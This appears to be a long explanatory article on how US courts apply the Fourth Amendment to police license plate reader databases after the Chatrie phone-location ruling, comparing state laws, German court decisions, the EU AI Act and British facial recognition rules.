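In most of the United States, a police officer can search stored license plate reads without asking a judge. Whether that is lawful depends on the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. A Fourth Amendment search is a government intrusion on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Police generally need a warrant to conduct one, and a judge may issue it only if there is probable cause and the warrant describes precisely what police will search. If looking up a car's plate reads isn't a search in this sense, the amendment doesn't limit it, even when the officer has no reason to look.

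Courts have used this test since *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 wiretapping case. Before that, they mainly asked whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. The latest major ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), concerns phones but builds on cases about cars, and judges have begun applying it to license plate readers.

### From a beeper to a phone

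In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't a search, because someone driving on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another. The defendant had warned that such a ruling would let police watch any citizen they liked, and the Court replied that different constitutional principles might apply if police ever adopted "dragnet type law enforcement practices". Drivers now cite that reply when they challenge the use of license plate readers, while police cite the holding about public roads.

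The Supreme Court considered 28 days of GPS tracking in *United States v. Jones* (2012), where Justice Alito wrote that the old protections of privacy had been practical. Five justices found a search because police had physically attached the tracker to the car. An overlapping group of five thought that tracking a car for so long invaded the driver's privacy even without physical contact. Plate readers don't touch the car, so drivers who object to them have to rely on this broader view.

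In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops obtained the location records of a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, from his phone companies without a warrant. The records contained 12,898 locations, about 101 a day, each accurate only to an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records is a search. It reasoned that people carry their phones into homes and doctors' offices, and that the companies keep records on everyone, so police can retrace the movements of someone nobody suspected at the time. The Court called its decision narrow. It didn't decide whether police could obtain less than a week of records without a warrant, and said it wasn't questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras.

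In *Carpenter*, the government relied mainly on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. The doctrine comes from two cases in the 1970s about a customer's bank records and the numbers dialled on a landline. The Court refused to extend it to phone location records, because they reveal far more than a list of phone numbers and because nobody can use a mobile phone without producing them.

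### The mosaic theory

The mosaic theory is the legal view that many observations, each lawful alone, can together amount to a Fourth Amendment search. A federal appeals court in Washington, DC, relied on it in 2010 in the case that became *Jones*. The judges wrote that someone who knows all of another person's travels can deduce whether he goes to church every week, drinks heavily or is unfaithful to his wife, and "not just one such fact about a person, but all such facts". A court that considered each read of Ana's car separately would not see that she goes to the clinic on Thursdays.

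Orin Kerr, the law professor who proposed equilibrium adjustment, has argued since 2012 that judges couldn't apply the mosaic theory consistently. They would have to decide how long surveillance must last before it becomes a search, which kinds of data to include, and how to count them. Suppose police have ten reads of Ana's car, four of her toll payments, and a detective's notes from an afternoon outside her house. A judge would have to decide whether these together amount to a search, whether another agency's reads count too, and whether the count restarts after a month's pause. The detective would need these answers before querying the database, when nobody knows how many reads the query will return.

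### Baltimore from the air

In 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial judges in Maryland, Virginia and three other states, considered aerial surveillance of Baltimore. *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia applied that ruling to license plate readers, describes the program. A contractor flew planes with cameras that covered about 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day. People and cars appeared as blurred dots, and the police could use the images for 45 days.

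A narrow majority of the judges held that police needed a warrant to look at the data. People appeared only as unnamed dots, but officers could follow a dot from place to place and use other information to work out who the person was. The record had gaps of many hours because the planes didn't fly at night or in bad weather, but the majority still thought the program resembled attaching an ankle monitor to everyone in the city. The judges in the majority distinguished it from a security camera on a street or an officer who follows someone for a while.

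The Baltimore ruling is the closest precedent for plate readers because the planes, like plate readers, recorded everyone but only outdoors. The city had grounded the planes before the ruling, after what the court called "mixed results".

### Nineteen phones near a bank

On 20 May 2019 an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed that he had approached from beside a church, apparently talking on a phone, but police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant for Google's Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. More than 500 million people had turned the service on.

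The warrant set out three steps:

1. Google gave police the locations, without names, of every phone within 150 metres of the credit union between half an hour before the robbery and half an hour after it. There were 19.
2. Police picked nine of these phones. Google supplied their locations over two hours, including places outside the circle, still without names.
3. Police picked three of the nine, and Google identified their users.

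One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area right after it. After more police work, prosecutors charged him with the robbery. Reverse searches like this spread quickly. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. It has since moved the location data onto users' phones and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

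The trial judge thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because officers had relied on it in good faith. The full Fourth Circuit then split seven to seven on whether police had conducted a search.

### Why two hours were enough

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that police conduct a search when they acquire someone's Location History. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, argued that the Court's reasons in *Carpenter* all applied at least as strongly here. Location History recorded about 720 positions a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could show which floor of a building a phone was on. Users also consulted it themselves to remember a restaurant or see how far they had walked, so it was more like a private journal than a phone company's technical records.

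The government mainly argued that two hours of location data reveal too little for the Fourth Amendment to apply. In effect, it wanted an exemption for searches covering less than some number of hours. Kagan replied that even one visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can be private, and that police could use two hours of data to see who attended a political rally.

More fundamentally, she wrote, the Court has never held that protection begins only when an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees nothing but a rug has still searched the house. The Court found a search in *Katz* even though the police had only 18 minutes of recordings.

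A request for two hours of location records also gives police more than two hours of following someone would, because they can wait until a crime has happened and then pick the two hours that matter. An officer who follows a man sees only what he happens to do in that time, which may be nothing. Kagan therefore treated the short period as a convenience for police rather than a limit on their power.

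She also raised some of the counting problems that critics see in the mosaic theory. If the limit were six hours, could an officer ask for records from 6 a.m. to noon, and then from 12:30 to 6:30? Would state and federal investigators of the same crime get six hours each? Courts no longer need to answer these questions for phone locations, because even a short extract is a search, but they still do for any technology that invades privacy only when it collects enough data.

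The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, arguing that Chatrie must have chosen to share his movements because only about a third of Google's account holders used Location History. Kagan noted that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and had warned Android users that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it. Almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, also requires them to opt in to something. The Court didn't abolish the doctrine, so police can still get bank records without a warrant. It also didn't address location data that agencies buy from brokers, since Google had produced Chatrie's data in response to a warrant.

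Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote but would drop the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test. He thought the data belonged to Chatrie, much as a paper diary would, and that police had searched his property. He also asked why tracking a man digitally for two hours invades his privacy when an officer may follow him for just as long. Kagan's best answer is that the officer has to choose those two hours in advance.

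### The dissenters' case

Justice Alito, whose opinion in *Jones* had helped to establish that prolonged tracking can be a search, thought the Court had gone much too far. He argued that two hours was the kind of "brief stretch" *Carpenter* had contrasted with prolonged tracking, that the circle centred on a credit union, which is a public place, and that most people with Google accounts managed without Location History. He also thought the Court should not have decided the case, because Google had already made the technique obsolete and Chatrie's conviction would almost certainly stand on good-faith grounds.

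Alito's strongest argument was to ask why phone locations should require a warrant when bank records don't. Debit and credit cards are nearly as hard to live without as phones, and bank records can show which church someone gives money to and whether they have seen a psychiatrist. He also asked where Amazon purchases and Google searches fall, and the majority opinion gives no general test for deciding. Alito expects the warrant requirement to spread to all forms of digital surveillance, which he considers a mistake. Someone worried about that surveillance could agree with his prediction and welcome the change.

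Justice Clarence Thomas joined the part of Alito's dissent about whether to hear the case, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined most of its analysis of *Carpenter*. Barrett wrote separately that she did not object to *Carpenter*, but that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

### What the Fourth Circuit must now decide

The Constitution forbids only unreasonable searches, and police had a warrant. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether each of the warrant's three steps rested on probable cause and described the search precisely enough. Chatrie compares the first step to a general warrant, which lets officers search wherever they like. At the later steps, police chose whose data to examine, and the warrant said only that they would "attempt to narrow down the list".

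Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled the later steps invalid. She pointed out that officers had first asked for more data on all 19 phones and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even the shorter list revealed people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital. A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have since urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad, according to Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*.

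The answer could greatly affect how police use plate readers. Asking which cars passed Ana's streetlight between 8:00 and 8:30 is much like the warrant's first step. If courts decide that this question requires a warrant and that no warrant can cover everyone in an area, police couldn't lawfully ask it except in emergencies. If courts require a warrant but accept the first step, police could ask once a judge approved the place and time.

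### Two ways to apply *Chatrie* to plate readers

The ruling helps drivers because it rejects the idea that a brief search is harmless. If looking up a plate is a search, an officer can't avoid the warrant requirement by asking for only one day's plate reads. Kagan's concern about records that cover everyone and that police can search after the fact also applies to plate-reader networks.

But the ruling also gives police arguments for plate readers. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper had followed a car on public roads, where anybody could see it, while a phone goes indoors with its owner. A plate reader records only cars in view of a camera, and nobody keeps its records as a personal journal. Those records are also much sparser than Location History. Two hours of Location History contains about 60 positions, whereas Oakland's cameras seem to read the average vehicle 37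 times in a month.

Being on a public road doesn't by itself decide whether tracking invades a person's privacy. The tracker in *Jones* followed a car on public roads for four weeks, and five justices still thought it invaded the driver's privacy. The Baltimore planes recorded only what people did outside. In both cases, however, police could follow someone's movements continuously for hours. Courts have not resolved whether scattered sightings are similar enough to a continuous track.

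### Norfolk's 75 places

Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued Norfolk, Virginia, over its 176 Flock cameras. In four and a half months, the cameras had photographed one driver's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times. Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city in January 2026, five months before *Chatrie*.

Police had never looked up either driver, so Davis held that the drivers could challenge the recording and storage of their movements, but not searches of the database. Law-abiding drivers who sue often face this problem. A criminal defendant whose car police did look up can challenge the search, but is usually much less sympathetic.

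Davis still considered what a search could have revealed. The cameras were in 75 clusters across a city of 66 square miles. They got a full read of each driver's plate two or three times a day, although both drivers were among the 5% whom the system recorded most. In *Carpenter*, police had 30 to 50 times as many locations a day. When the cameras caught a driver more than once in a day, the sightings were typically 45 to 50 minutes and several miles apart. Davis compared this to covering each of the Baltimore images with black paper and punching 75 holes in the paper.

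The drivers argued that police could fill the gaps with other evidence, such as doorbell footage or a stakeout. Davis replied that the more detective work police need, the less the cameras themselves track anyone. He accepted that a camera beside a church could show who probably worships there, but thought one such fact revealed far less than the whole of a person's movements.

He found that plate-reader surveillance could become unconstitutional at some point, but in Norfolk the answer was "not today". If cameras stood on one street corner after another, he wrote, the answer might resemble the views about long-term tracking in *Jones*. The ruling gives cities little guidance, because nobody knows how many cameras would be too many. Oakland has 290, and if the council bought another 50, it couldn't tell whether the larger network was constitutional until somebody sued.

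Part of Davis's reasoning is harder to defend after *Chatrie*. He relied heavily on how few sightings police had, and Kagan wrote that the quantity of information doesn't matter once the Fourth Amendment applies. But she was describing an extract from a nearly complete record. A judge could still follow Davis and find that a plate-reader database isn't complete enough for the amendment to apply.

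### A California plate in Oklahoma

Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, looked up a car in Flock's database when his only ground for suspicion was its California plates. Reason reports that he entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" to justify the search, though he had seen no violation and had no evidence to support an investigation. The search returned a month of records, with more than fifty sightings across multiple states.

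Prosecutors charged the driver, Melisa Kyle, with trafficking methamphetamine. On 1 October 2026 Judge Sara Hill threw out the plate-reader evidence. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*, reports that Hill cited *Chatrie* repeatedly and found that the searches were "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice", echoing the exception in *Knotts*. Her ruling was one of the first in federal court to find that searching past plate reads can violate the Fourth Amendment. It requires a warrant for some plate-reader searches, but not necessarily all, and it doesn't bind other judges.

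Hill and Davis disagreed even though their cases involved similar numbers of sightings. At two or three reads a day and 21 days of storage, Norfolk would have held about 42 to 63 reads of each driver at any time, roughly as many as Alaniz got. But Hill was judging an actual search that had almost no justification and returned results from several states instead of one city, and she could draw on *Chatrie*.

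A defendant in Alabama, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex, soon asked a federal court to exclude plate-reader evidence, citing Hill's ruling. Judge Bill Lewis refused in late November, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). Lewis relied on the rule in *Knotts* that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads. He described a read as a snapshot that exists only if a car passes a camera. Hill had warned that growing networks could resemble a fleet of drones over a city, but Lewis answered that a court must judge the system as it is, without speculating about its future.

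That is a fair reply to the point about drones. It doesn't deal with the fifty sightings, which the Oklahoma deputy had already obtained.

### The earlier rulings

Most earlier cases involved far fewer sightings. *N.D.Ohio*, a post on a legal blog, quotes a federal ruling from Ohio that lists two images in one case, three locations in another and five or six results in a third. Police in such cases had learned little more than a patient officer might have. The Ohio judge called the evidence in his own case "a qualitative leap forward" from most of the earlier cases. He warned that such evidence risked being excluded if police had no warrant, but he still admitted it in this case.

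In *United States v. Sturdivant*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio ruled on plate-reader searches in a robbery investigation. It called the question "close and difficult", then found that the reads showed separate points with long gaps between them. In *United States v. Martin*, a case about Flock cameras in Richmond, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia reasoned that the cameras capture images of places, not of individuals.

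| Case | Cameras or sightings | Was it a search? | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bowers*, Pennsylvania, 2021 | 106 sightings at 33 locations in four and a half months | No | Nowhere near the constant tracking of a phone |
| *Martin*, Virginia, 2024 | One query returned 2,500 results, the maximum | No | The cameras didn't track the whole of his movements |
| *Jackson*, Kansas, 2025 | 160 cameras | No | Limited compared with Baltimore's planes or phone tracking |
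| *Church*, Virginia state appeals court, 2025 | 172 cameras in Norfolk | No | Less intrusive than phone masts or the planes |
| *Schmidt*, Virginia, January 2026 | 176 cameras in 75 clusters; about 475 and 325 photographs | No | Too few sightings to show the whole of anyone's movements |
| *Kyle*, Oklahoma, October 2026 | More than 50 sightings in a month, in several states | Yes | Close to dragnet surveillance |
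| Judge Lewis's ruling, Alabama, November 2026 | Not reported | No | Snapshots of a car on public roads |

### Whether the law is turning

The law professor Matthew Tokson argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that courts have begun to change course, and that recent federal and state cases indicate that plate readers are unconstitutional. The timing of the rulings in the table gives his view some support, because all but two came before *Chatrie*, when judges could still treat a short search as too small to matter.

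Reason, which sympathises with the challenges, described them in early October as "almost uniformly unsuccessful". The day after Hill ruled, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit that claimed San Jose's cameras violated the state constitution. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* cites a Washington appeals court that found the comparison with phone tracking "uncompelling". The company also told the Washington Post that other recent decisions in Oklahoma had gone against Hill's view, and that it expected a higher court to overturn her ruling.

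Reason is clearly right about the count of cases, and the Alabama ruling has since strengthened its position. Tokson's article came out two weeks before that ruling, and its headline makes the trend sound more settled than it is. But most of these decisions come from trial judges, who don't have to follow one another, and a single appeals court ruling could carry more weight than a dozen of them in the states that court covers.

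The Norfolk case may produce such a decision. The drivers' lawyers, from the Institute for Justice, filed their *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026) with the Fourth Circuit in April. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* argues that the cameras' wide-ranging capabilities make their use a search. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* stresses that these systems collect sensitive location data on people not suspected of any crime and combine it in interconnected databases. The Fourth Circuit decided the Baltimore case and must now apply *Chatrie*, so the drivers have a better chance there than in most courts. The court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

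In another appeal under way in Texas, a man convicted over armed robberies argues that police violated his rights by tracking him with Flock cameras (Jones and Freemon, 2026, *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights*). Even if the court finds the search unlawful, his conviction may stand, because prosecutors can argue, as they did in Chatrie's case, that officers acted in good faith in searching plate reads when nearly every court allowed it.

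## Legal safeguards

A court can rule only on the case in front of it, so a decision that police need a warrant to search plate reads would not settle how long police may keep the reads or who else may see them. Legislatures can settle both, but few have. At least 16 states had passed laws on plate readers or their data by 2020, according to the Brennan Center's *Automatic License Plate Readers* (2020), and only three states passed such laws in 2025, according to WTOP's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025). The United States also has no general data protection law like the European Union's, as Live Science's *AI systems are enabling mass surveillance in the US* points out, so an American driver's protection depends mostly on which state the camera is in.

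Washington's Driver Privacy Act, which took effect on 30 March 2026, is one of the strictest state laws. It restricts almost every step, from recording data to searching it (Washington State Legislature, *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002*, 2026). Both parties supported it, but some advocates think the final version was weakened too much, according to OPB's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026).

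### How long police may keep reads

A retention limit is the simplest safeguard, because nobody can search a record that no longer exists. The table shows how many reads of Ana's car the police could hold at any time under different limits if cameras record it twelve times a month.

| Where | Limit for reads that match nothing | Reads of Ana's car |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | None, except just after she passes a camera |
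| Senator Josh Hawley's federal bill | 10 days | About 4 |
| Virginia and Washington | 21 days | About 8 |
| Oakland | 30 days | 12 |
| Britain | 1 year | 144 |
| New Jersey | Up to 3 years | 432 |

Three weeks is long enough to reveal a weekly habit. Any 21-day period contains three Thursdays, so police in Virginia or Washington could still find all three of Ana's visits to the kidney clinic. Under a ten-day limit, they would find at most two.

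New Hampshire nearly abolishes retrospective searches of number plate reads. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, police may not record or transmit reads anywhere, and must destroy them within three minutes unless an alarm led to an arrest, a citation, protective custody or the discovery of a missing or wanted vehicle. The scanners also must not be able to photograph the people in the car. Police can still get alerts for stolen cars, which is the use that trials have tested best. The law was due to lapse on 1 January 2027, but HB1059, which the governor signed in May 2026, cancelled the repeal. No member of either committee that considered the bill voted against it.

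Police object to deletion deadlines because they often learn about a crime after the license plate reads are gone. A victim may report an assault months afterwards, when even Washington's police would have deleted the reads. Deletion can also hurt an innocent suspect, since a read can prove that a car was somewhere else, as it did for Hugo Parra in San Diego.

The ACLU's *Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) offers a partial solution. A government agency or a criminal defendant could send a sworn written request to preserve specified reads, and the police would have to keep them while the requester sought a court order for access. Someone has to make the request before the deadline, so this does not help with a crime that nobody reports until later. A legislature has to decide how many such cases it will accept.

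Exceptions can also weaken a limit. Virginia lets police keep reads for an ongoing investigation, a prosecution or a civil action, according to the Falls Church News-Press (2026). Such exceptions are hard to avoid because courts need the evidence, but once a detective copies a month of Ana's reads into a case file, the 21-day rule no longer applies to them.

### What an officer needs before searching

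Other laws let police keep the reads but restrict who may look at them. Washington's police may search only for a vehicle that is:

- stolen
- associated with a missing or endangered person
- registered to someone with an outstanding warrant for a felony or gross misdemeanour
- related to or involved in a felony or gross misdemeanour

Washington Senate Bill 6002's list of permitted uses for plate readers includes investigating gross misdemeanours, such as shoplifting, so it covers a great deal of police work. Flock Safety's *What Does Washington Senate Bill 6002 Mean for ALPR Use in Washington* (2026) assures its customers that they can keep using plate readers for most criminal investigations. But the list excludes searches made out of curiosity, such as an Oklahoma deputy's search for a driver who seemed suspicious only because of a California plate.

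The officer decides whether a search qualifies, and must log the offence and a case number or emergency call number. Deliberate misuse is a crime, and people harmed by a violation can sue. The logging requirement should deter stalking, because an officer who wants to follow an ex-girlfriend has to invent a case, which an auditor could check. It wouldn't have stopped the Texas abortion search, which was part of a real investigation.

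A warrant requirement means a judge, rather than the police, decides whether to allow a search. Representative Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, has introduced a bill that would require police to get a warrant before using license plate readers, according to TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional*. No judge would have approved the Georgia police chief's 600 searches for his ex-girlfriend and her daughter. Senator Hawley's bill would instead require written approval from within the police, which is a weaker safeguard when the chief is misusing the system.

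Warrants would also slow police down. San Jose's officers searched the city's licence-plate reads 261,711 times in a year. If a judge spent ten minutes on each search, that would take about 43,600 hours, or a year's full-time work for 24 judges. Police would presumably make far fewer searches if they needed warrants. Many of the searches they gave up would have turned up nothing, but some would have led to evidence. In the Oklahoma case, the deputy found about 91 pounds of methamphetamine after a search that no judge would have authorised.

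A list of passing cars is most useful early in an investigation, when police may lack probable cause against any particular car. A lower standard, such as reasonable suspicion, would let them search sooner but would prevent fewer unjustified searches. Whichever standard a legislature chooses will limit searches of stored records, but the cameras will still record just as many people.

Washington also restricts what police may do after an alert. A match alone isn't reasonable suspicion for a stop. Unless officers have other grounds for the stop, they must compare the plate on the car with the picture and confirm by other means that the number is on a permitted list. New Hampshire has nearly the same rule. If the officer in Sherwood, Arkansas, had followed it, he wouldn't have stopped a family because of a misread plate. Officers can still misread a plate when they check it, however, and Washington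 excludes evidence from court only if the violation was "knowing", which doesn't cover a careless check.

### Sharing reads and buying data

A strict local rule offers little protection if an officer elsewhere can search the same plate reads under a looser one. Washington State bars its agencies from disclosing reads except as required in a judicial proceeding. Agencies may give direct access only to other state and local agencies that the law authorises to collect reads. They may not use plate readers for immigration enforcement, to investigate protected health care, or to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, such as a demonstration.

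The law also requires the companies that run the systems to switch off sharing with unauthorised agencies by default, and bars them from changing the sharing settings without the Washington agency's knowledge or consent. These rules address a common failure elsewhere, where cities found that outsiders had had access to their cameras for months.

Vermont's legislature set strict rules for plate-reader data more than a decade ago, when no national camera network existed. The state's police told legislators that they no longer used such surveillance. But Rose (2026), in *Vermont lawmakers tried to curb license plate surveillance*, found that the police had searched cameras in other states more than 100 times since 2023 to follow people under investigation who travelled there. A state that wants to restrict its police's use of plate readers has to cover searches of other states' cameras as well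 as the data its police collect themselves.

Bans on sharing license plate reads make it harder to catch criminals who cross state lines, as car thieves often do. Even with a ban, federal investigators can obtain reads with a warrant or a valid subpoena, so a state that keeps records of its residents' movements can't guarantee that immigration officers will never see them.

Police can also avoid a rule about their own cameras by buying data from a company. Washington forbids its agencies to buy license plate reads and requires them to get a warrant for privately held ones, such as those from a repossession company's cameras. The agencies don't need a warrant to see reads from their own cameras.

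For phone data, the main federal proposal is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed the bill, partly because it would leave foreign governments and private companies free to buy data that American investigators could not. Unlike American police, however, foreign governments cannot arrest people in the United States. Montana adopted a similar rule for its own agencies in 2025.

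Banning agencies from buying data would make aggregation harder by cutting off one of its richest sources. But the federal bill covers records from phone and internet services, so it probably wouldn't stop an agency from buying license plate scans collected by tow trucks.

### Germany's rules on checking and analysing

American laws mostly restrict what police keep, search and share. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has also ruled on licence plate checks that produce no match and on the analysis of data that police already hold, two steps that Americans tend to overlook.

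German constitutional law gives people a right to informational self-determination, or the right to decide how others use data about them. In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court held that an automated license plate check didn't interfere with this right if the computer found no match and deleted the plate immediately. It reversed this position in December 2018, in a case about Bavaria. The judges reasoned that police deliberately check every car to find out whether it is wanted, so even a driver whose plate matches nothing has undergone a check. The court added that in a free society, people should generally be able to travel without the state registering them at will or making them prove that they are law-abiding.

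Germany's constitutional court allows automated license plate checks only for a purpose of considerable weight, and it found parts of Bavaria's law unconstitutional because they allowed checks for less important purposes. The German state must therefore justify using a plate reader even if the device discards non-matching plates within seconds, a practice that raises almost no constitutional question in the United States. The German rule is the only safeguard in this section that treats checking people without suspicion as an intrusion even when no record is kept.

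In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police join and analyse their databases automatically. Hesse's police were using hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir's software. The court found that such analysis intruded on people's rights even though police already held the data. Police would be using the data for a purpose other than the original one, and the analysis could produce new knowledge about people, including victims and witnesses in the files.

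The more intrusive the software's capabilities, the stricter the rules must be. Searching a small set of files for a match is a minor intrusion. Using a system that draws on vast amounts of data, searches without a particular lead and learns its own criteria is a serious one. Police may use such a system only to protect something as important as life or liberty, and only when facts point to a specific danger. If a legislature wants a lower threshold for use, it must limit the data and methods the software may use.

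The German court's approach partly answers Orin Kerr's objection to the mosaic theory, under which an American judge has to decide afterwards how many reads were too many. The German court asks legislators to decide in advance which data police may combine and how, so an officer can know whether a search is allowed before running it.

In its judgment, the court struck down Hamburg's provision but gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to amend its law, and Hesse's police kept their platform. Bavaria has since passed a law for its own Palantir system, and Baden-Württemberg authorised automated analysis in November 2025. The Society for Civil Rights, the Berlin group behind the 2023 case, has filed new complaints against several of these laws. It argues that they still let police analyse data about too many people who have done nothing wrong.

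Washington's license plate reader law doesn't normally cover video from dashboard and body cameras, but it does once someone converts the video into text or makes it searchable by plate, person or face. Its list of permitted uses may also restrict how police analyze plate reads. Officers can compare reads with official databases, or with plates and vehicle characteristics that someone has entered. A search for every car that drove to the border and back uses neither as its starting point, so the law seems to forbid it, though it doesn't mention such searches. A strict reading might even rule out a search for every car that passed one streetlight, although no court has yet said so.

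### Europe's partial ban on live facial recognition

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, which includes live facial recognition. The ban has applied since February 2025, with exceptions when the technology is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- a targeted search for a missing person or for a victim of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
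- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in a listed serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country must first pass its own law to allow any of these uses. Police then need approval from a judge or an independent authority for each one, though in an emergency they can start immediately and apply within 24 hours. They may use the software only to confirm the identity of the people they are specifically looking for. The Metropolitan Police's deployment at Carnival, with 18,681 people on its watchlist, would be very hard to justify under these rules.

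When police get permission under one of the exceptions to look for a kidnapper at a railway station, the software still has to examine everyone who walks through. The Act limits how often police can do this and whom they can look for, but critics worry that once a city has installed the cameras for rare emergencies, it will start treating more situations as emergencies.

The ban also covers only live identification. Police who run the same software on recorded video need authorisation within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification of a suspect from objective evidence. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this rule, along with others in the same part of the Act, until December 2027 at the latest. People therefore have less protection against retrospective search, which may reveal more about a person's life than a live alert does.

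Article 5 of the EU AI Act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality traits. This ban doesn't cover most pattern searches, because police usually combine a profile with facts about what a person did. Ordinary plate readers fall outside the facial recognition ban because they read number plates, not physical features.

### Bills in Congress

In the United States, members of both parties introduced bills against license plate readers during 2026. EPIC (2026) supported an amendment to that year's highway bill, and the Washington Examiner's *Your car is being tracked without a warrant* described a House bill filed in July. Representative Burlison introduced another with Representative Thomas Massie. The best known is the Ban Flock Act, which Representative Ocasio-Cortez announced in *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026)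 two days after Senator Hawley's bill appeared. Smalley (2026) compared these two bills in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Highway bill amendment | Scott Perry (Republican), Chuy García (Democrat) | Ban plate readers for anything except tolls |
| Protection Against Mass Surveillance Act | Tim Burchett (Republican) | Bar federal agencies from using plate readers and biometric tools, and keep any data they do obtain out of court |
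| Stop Flock Abuse Act | Josh Hawley (Republican) | Limit retention to ten days, require written approval and supervisors' audits, and ban facial recognition on the cameras |
| Ban Flock Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Jeff Merkley and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (Democrats) | Bar federal agencies from using plate readers, and withhold federal funding from states and cities that use them |
| Flock-Off Act | Eric Burlison and Thomas Massie (Republicans) | Stop federal money from paying for AI plate readers and biometric cameras, except for tolls and within a mile of the land borders |

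The Ban Flock Act applies to every manufacturer, not only Flock, and it wouldn't directly ban local police from using plate readers. Congress generally can't give orders to state and city police, so the bill would make their governments choose between the cameras and federal money. If that means all federal money, few cities could afford to keep the cameras, but the Supreme Court has limited how much financial pressure Congress can put on states. The Flock-Off Act is milder because a city could still buy cameras with its own money.

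A ban is the only safeguard that reaches every feature of the new systems, because it prevents the recording that the rest depends on. That is why the ACLU, which published model rules for plate readers in February, told a Senate subcommittee in September that the best protection was to have no plate readers. A ban would also give up all the benefits of the cameras, including the fall in car theft and the solving of an occasional murder that police couldn't otherwise have solved.

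Washington's ban on agencies collecting plate reads applies only at schools, courts, places of worship, food banks, and facilities that handle immigration matters or protected health care. This would do little for Ana, because protected health care means reproductive and gender-affirming care, which doesn't include her kidney clinic. Even at a church, the ban covers little more than the building, its car park, and the way in and out, so a camera at the next junction could still show who drives past every Sunday.

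### Britain's rules for faces

Britain is outside the EU, and Parliament has passed no law specifically about live facial recognition. Police rely on their general powers, along with data protection, equality and human rights law. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this in court after South Wales Police used the cameras near him in Cardiff in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. The software almost immediately deleted the faces of people who weren't on the watchlist, but the courts accepted that scanning them interfered with their right to private life.

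Bridges won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020, on three grounds. The force's policy left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to deploy the cameras. Its assessment of the effects on privacy was inadequate, and the force hadn't done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court didn't find the deployments disproportionate, since their effect on Bridges was slight. A force could therefore comply by writing a better policy, and police use of the technology has grown enormously since.

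The latest challenge is to the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition in London. Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom police stopped near London Bridge in 2024 after a false match, brought the case with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the Met's policy still gave officers too much choice about where to put the cameras. The High Court heard the case in January 2026, and the Met was still scanning crowds that October.

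In December 2025 the government began a consultation on a specific legal framework for facial recognition and similar technologies. It asked when police should be allowed to use them, who should authorise their use, and whether a new regulator should oversee them. The following month it announced plans to increase the number of camera vans from ten to 50. A clear statute would improve on a patchwork of policies, but ministers evidently expect police to use more facial recognition under it.

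### Councils, auditors and cancelled contracts

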